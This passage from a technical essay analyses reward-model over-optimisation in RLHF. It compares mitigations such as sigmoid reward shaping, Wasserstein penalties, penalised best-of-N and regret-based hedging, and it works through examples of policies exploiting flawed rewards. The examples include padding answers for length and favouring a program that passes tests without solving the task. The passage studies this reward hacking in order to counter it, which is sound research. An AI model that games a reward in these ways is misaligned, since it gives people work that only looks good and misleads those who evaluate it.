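where α and β are now constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The curve is back at its starting value when log d = α/β, which is a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

Over-optimisation also appears in methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, so it evidently does not require a steep one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments, and the same formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact form of the curve is uncertain.

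More recent experiments show the same divergence between learned reward and quality. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and judged it with a larger reward model. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the judge's score peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, by which point the learned reward had risen by 2.80. Because the judge was also a reward model, this measures disagreement between two networks rather than disagreement with people.

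Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a value function alongside the policy, and its performance collapsed. After one pass over the data, a language model judge preferred the policy to the model it started from in 0.1% of comparisons adjusted for length. Its average response length had risen from 899 to 2,008.

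None of these studies isolates the Lipschitz constant as the cause. They vary the size of the reward model, its training data or the method of policy training, any of which could change accuracy and slope together. Separating the two would require training equally accurate reward models with different slopes, then training a policy against each with the same reward range and KL penalty.

Some over-optimisation probably has nothing to do with steepness, since a policy can earn undeserved reward from a smooth reward model by padding its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that less capable models rely more on simple features such as length. The transfer bound allows this failure because W is large when the policy moves a long way.

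### Bounding the reward

The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose limits the reward itself. They replace the learned reward r with

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response is better than the reference response.

The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, its value at zero, so the shaped reward has at most a quarter of the original Lipschitz constant. If the original constant is 1,000, the new one could still be 250. However, the shaped rewards of two responses can't differ by more than 1, and the slope shrinks as the score rises. At 5 points above the reference response, it is less than a hundredth of the original. The sigmoid also preserves order, so a flawed answer that the reward model ranks first still ranks first after shaping.

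In the example, ordinary answers now score 0.5 and the flawed one scores almost 1. A developer would have to reduce β to 0.25 to keep small differences in reward as influential as they were at β = 1. The flawed answer's advantage divided by β is then 2 instead of 10, and its share is 0.07%. With β = 0.05, the ratio is 10 again and the flawed answer's share is 69%.

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the shaped reward gave a length-adjusted win rate of 70.81% against the starting model. Their other results suggest that the shape of the function was not the main reason. Linearly rescaling the reward to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values so far, flattens no part of it more than any other, yet the win rate still reached 66.98%. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0%. Clipping does bound the reward, but the bounds rise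 with the average. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. These results are consistent with the original reward being too large relative to the KL penalty.

Fu and colleagues give another explanation, that large rewards make the value function hard to train. In their runs, the value function's loss was much steadier with the shaped reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value function, but GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which removes part of the problem even without shaping. Neither explanation depends on how far apart two texts are.

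### Charging the policy for distance

Wasserstein policy regularisation leaves the reward alone and limits the policy. In its pure form, it replaces the KL penalty with β times the Wasserstein distance from the reference model. This suits a Lipschitz error very well. If the error's constant is at most β, the transfer bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta \, W(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e].$$

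The last term does not depend on the policy, so raising the penalised reward also raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward.

If the error is steeper than β, a Wasserstein penalty can do worse than a KL penalty. The best policy under a Wasserstein penalty takes each response y that the reference model would write and moves it to the response y′ with the highest value of r(y′) − βd(y, y′). If the reward's Lipschitz constant is below β, any move would add more penalty than reward, so the best policy is the reference model itself. In the example, put the flawed answer at a distance of 1 from all the others, with β = 1. Moving any other answer to it raises the reward by 10 and the penalty by 1, so the policy always writes the flawed answer. Under the KL penalty, the policy wrote it only 69% of the time because the reference model gave it a low probability, but that probability has no effect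 here.

Na and colleagues use a modified penalty, which this calculation doesn't fully describe. Their smoothed distance between next-token probabilities allows transport from each token only to its 512 nearest neighbours. They compute it with a fast iterative method, which also gives a per-token penalty that they subtract from the reward. Each training step takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

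They also tried computing the distance with a trained critic, as in a Wasserstein GAN. In preliminary experiments, this restrained the policy too little and performed worse.

The smoothed penalty behaves much like a KL penalty in practice. The two had a correlation of 0.92 during training on summaries, though the Wasserstein penalty tended to be milder. The 61% win rate against KL training on summaries was for a policy with 2 billion parameters, and it fell to 53% with 7 billion. On programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 8.3% to 8.8%. These scores measure final quality at a tuned penalty weight, so they don't show whether the Wasserstein penalty delays over-optimisation.

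### Choosing a typical response

Best-of-N sampling chooses among N responses without training the policy, so it can select a rare flawed response only if that response is sampled. A response with a probability of 0.0001 appears in 0.16% of batches of 16 and 63% of batches of 10,000, so more samples can make the result worse. Ichihara and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and quality fell once N exceeded 16.

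The Wasserstein version keeps the response with the highest value of

$$r(y) - \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{emb}(y), \mathrm{emb}(y_j))\big),$$

which is its reward minus β times its average cosine distance from the batch. This limits which responses the method will choose and leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose one response scores 6 at an average distance of 0.4 and another scores 5.9 at a distance of 0.1. With β = 0.5, the second wins by 5.85 to 5.8. But cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the penalty never exceeds 1 at this β. An answer that is 10 points overrated will win whenever it appears.

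Ichihara and colleagues' worst-case guarantee for this penalty, which has a gap in its proof, concerns errors that change slowly with cosine distance. For a KL penalty, the guarantee covers every error that satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{e(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

Under this condition, the permitted overrating depends on how rare a response is. At β = 1, an overrating of 2 on the flawed answer adds 0.0007 to the sum, which a tiny underrating of the other answers can offset. An overrating of 10 adds 2.2, which breaks the condition whatever the other errors are. The KL guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case in which the flawed answer dominates the optimised model's output.

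Distance may not be the important part of these penalties. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a penalty based only on response length, and it did as well as or better than the more complicated versions.

### Hedging against a wrong reward

Wang and colleagues also use a Wasserstein distance, but it measures the distance between two sets of scores, not two texts. For each prompt, they list the learned rewards of all possible responses and consider every list of true rewards whose total difference from the learned list is at most δ. This puts no limit on slope, so the worst case can place the whole error δ on a single response, the kind of isolated error that a Lipschitz condition excludes.

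Their method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is again the shortfall from the best policy under the same true rewards. For example, if three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0, and δ is 1, always choosing the first risks a regret of 0.5, because the second could really be worth 3.5. Choosing the first 75% of the time and the second 25% reduces the worst-case regret to 0.375. The more usual approach, which maximises the worst-case reward, would choose each of them 50% of the time, even though the first has a higher learned reward.

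In practice, to spread out the policy, the method hedges by adding a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses. δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the experiment where GRPO's quality peaked at 1.27, this method reached 1.43, PPO 1.20 and the worst-case-reward approach 0.79. All four figures are averages over five runs.

The hedge helps most among responses with similar scores. If the flawed answer scores 10 and all the others score 0, the exact solution puts all the probability on the flawed answer for any δ up to 10. A developer worried about an isolated error of that size would have to choose a larger δ, which would make the policy favour high-scoring responses less strongly everywhere else.

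### When a small change in reward changes the policy

Even a smooth reward can produce unstable behaviour. If two answers score 1.000 and 0.999, the best policy without a KL penalty always gives the first. If retraining the reward model raises the second score by 0.002, the best policy always gives the second answer instead. Both reward functions can have a tiny Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz condition only limits how much a given reward function varies between texts, so a small change to the function itself can still completely change the best policy.

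The switch does little harm if the learned scores are accurate, since the two answers are then almost equally good. It can do a lot of harm if the scores omit something. For example, a reward model might barely distinguish a program that solves a problem from one that only passes its tests. Gleave and colleagues give a related example, in which the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward puts C above B. The agent chooses A and appears well trained, but when A is no longer available it chooses C, the worst of the three.

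A KL penalty removes the sudden switch. If no response's reward changes by more than ε, the ratio of any two responses' probabilities under the best policy changes by a factor of at most

$$e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

With ε = 0.001, that is 4% for β = 0.05 and about 485 million for β = 0.0001, so the penalty has to be large relative to the likely changes in reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for true quality. If the true and learned rewards are both bounded, the loss from using the learned reward is at most a constant times its root-mean-square error under the reference model.

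That constant depends on β and can be very large. In the example with the flawed answer, the error is confined to one response in 10,000, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.1, yet that response ends up with 69% of the probability. The KL penalty makes the policy change continuously with the reward, but a small change in the reward can still change the policy a lot.

These results also describe the best policy for a fixed reward, which training may not reach. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, PPO and GRPO achieved much less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence, while best-of-N came close to it. GRPO's usual normalisation also weakens the protection. In a group of two responses with scores of 1.000 and 0.999, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into about 1 and −1. Raising the lower score by 0.002 then reverses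 the training signal, and the KL penalty is weighed against a difference of 2 instead of 0.001.
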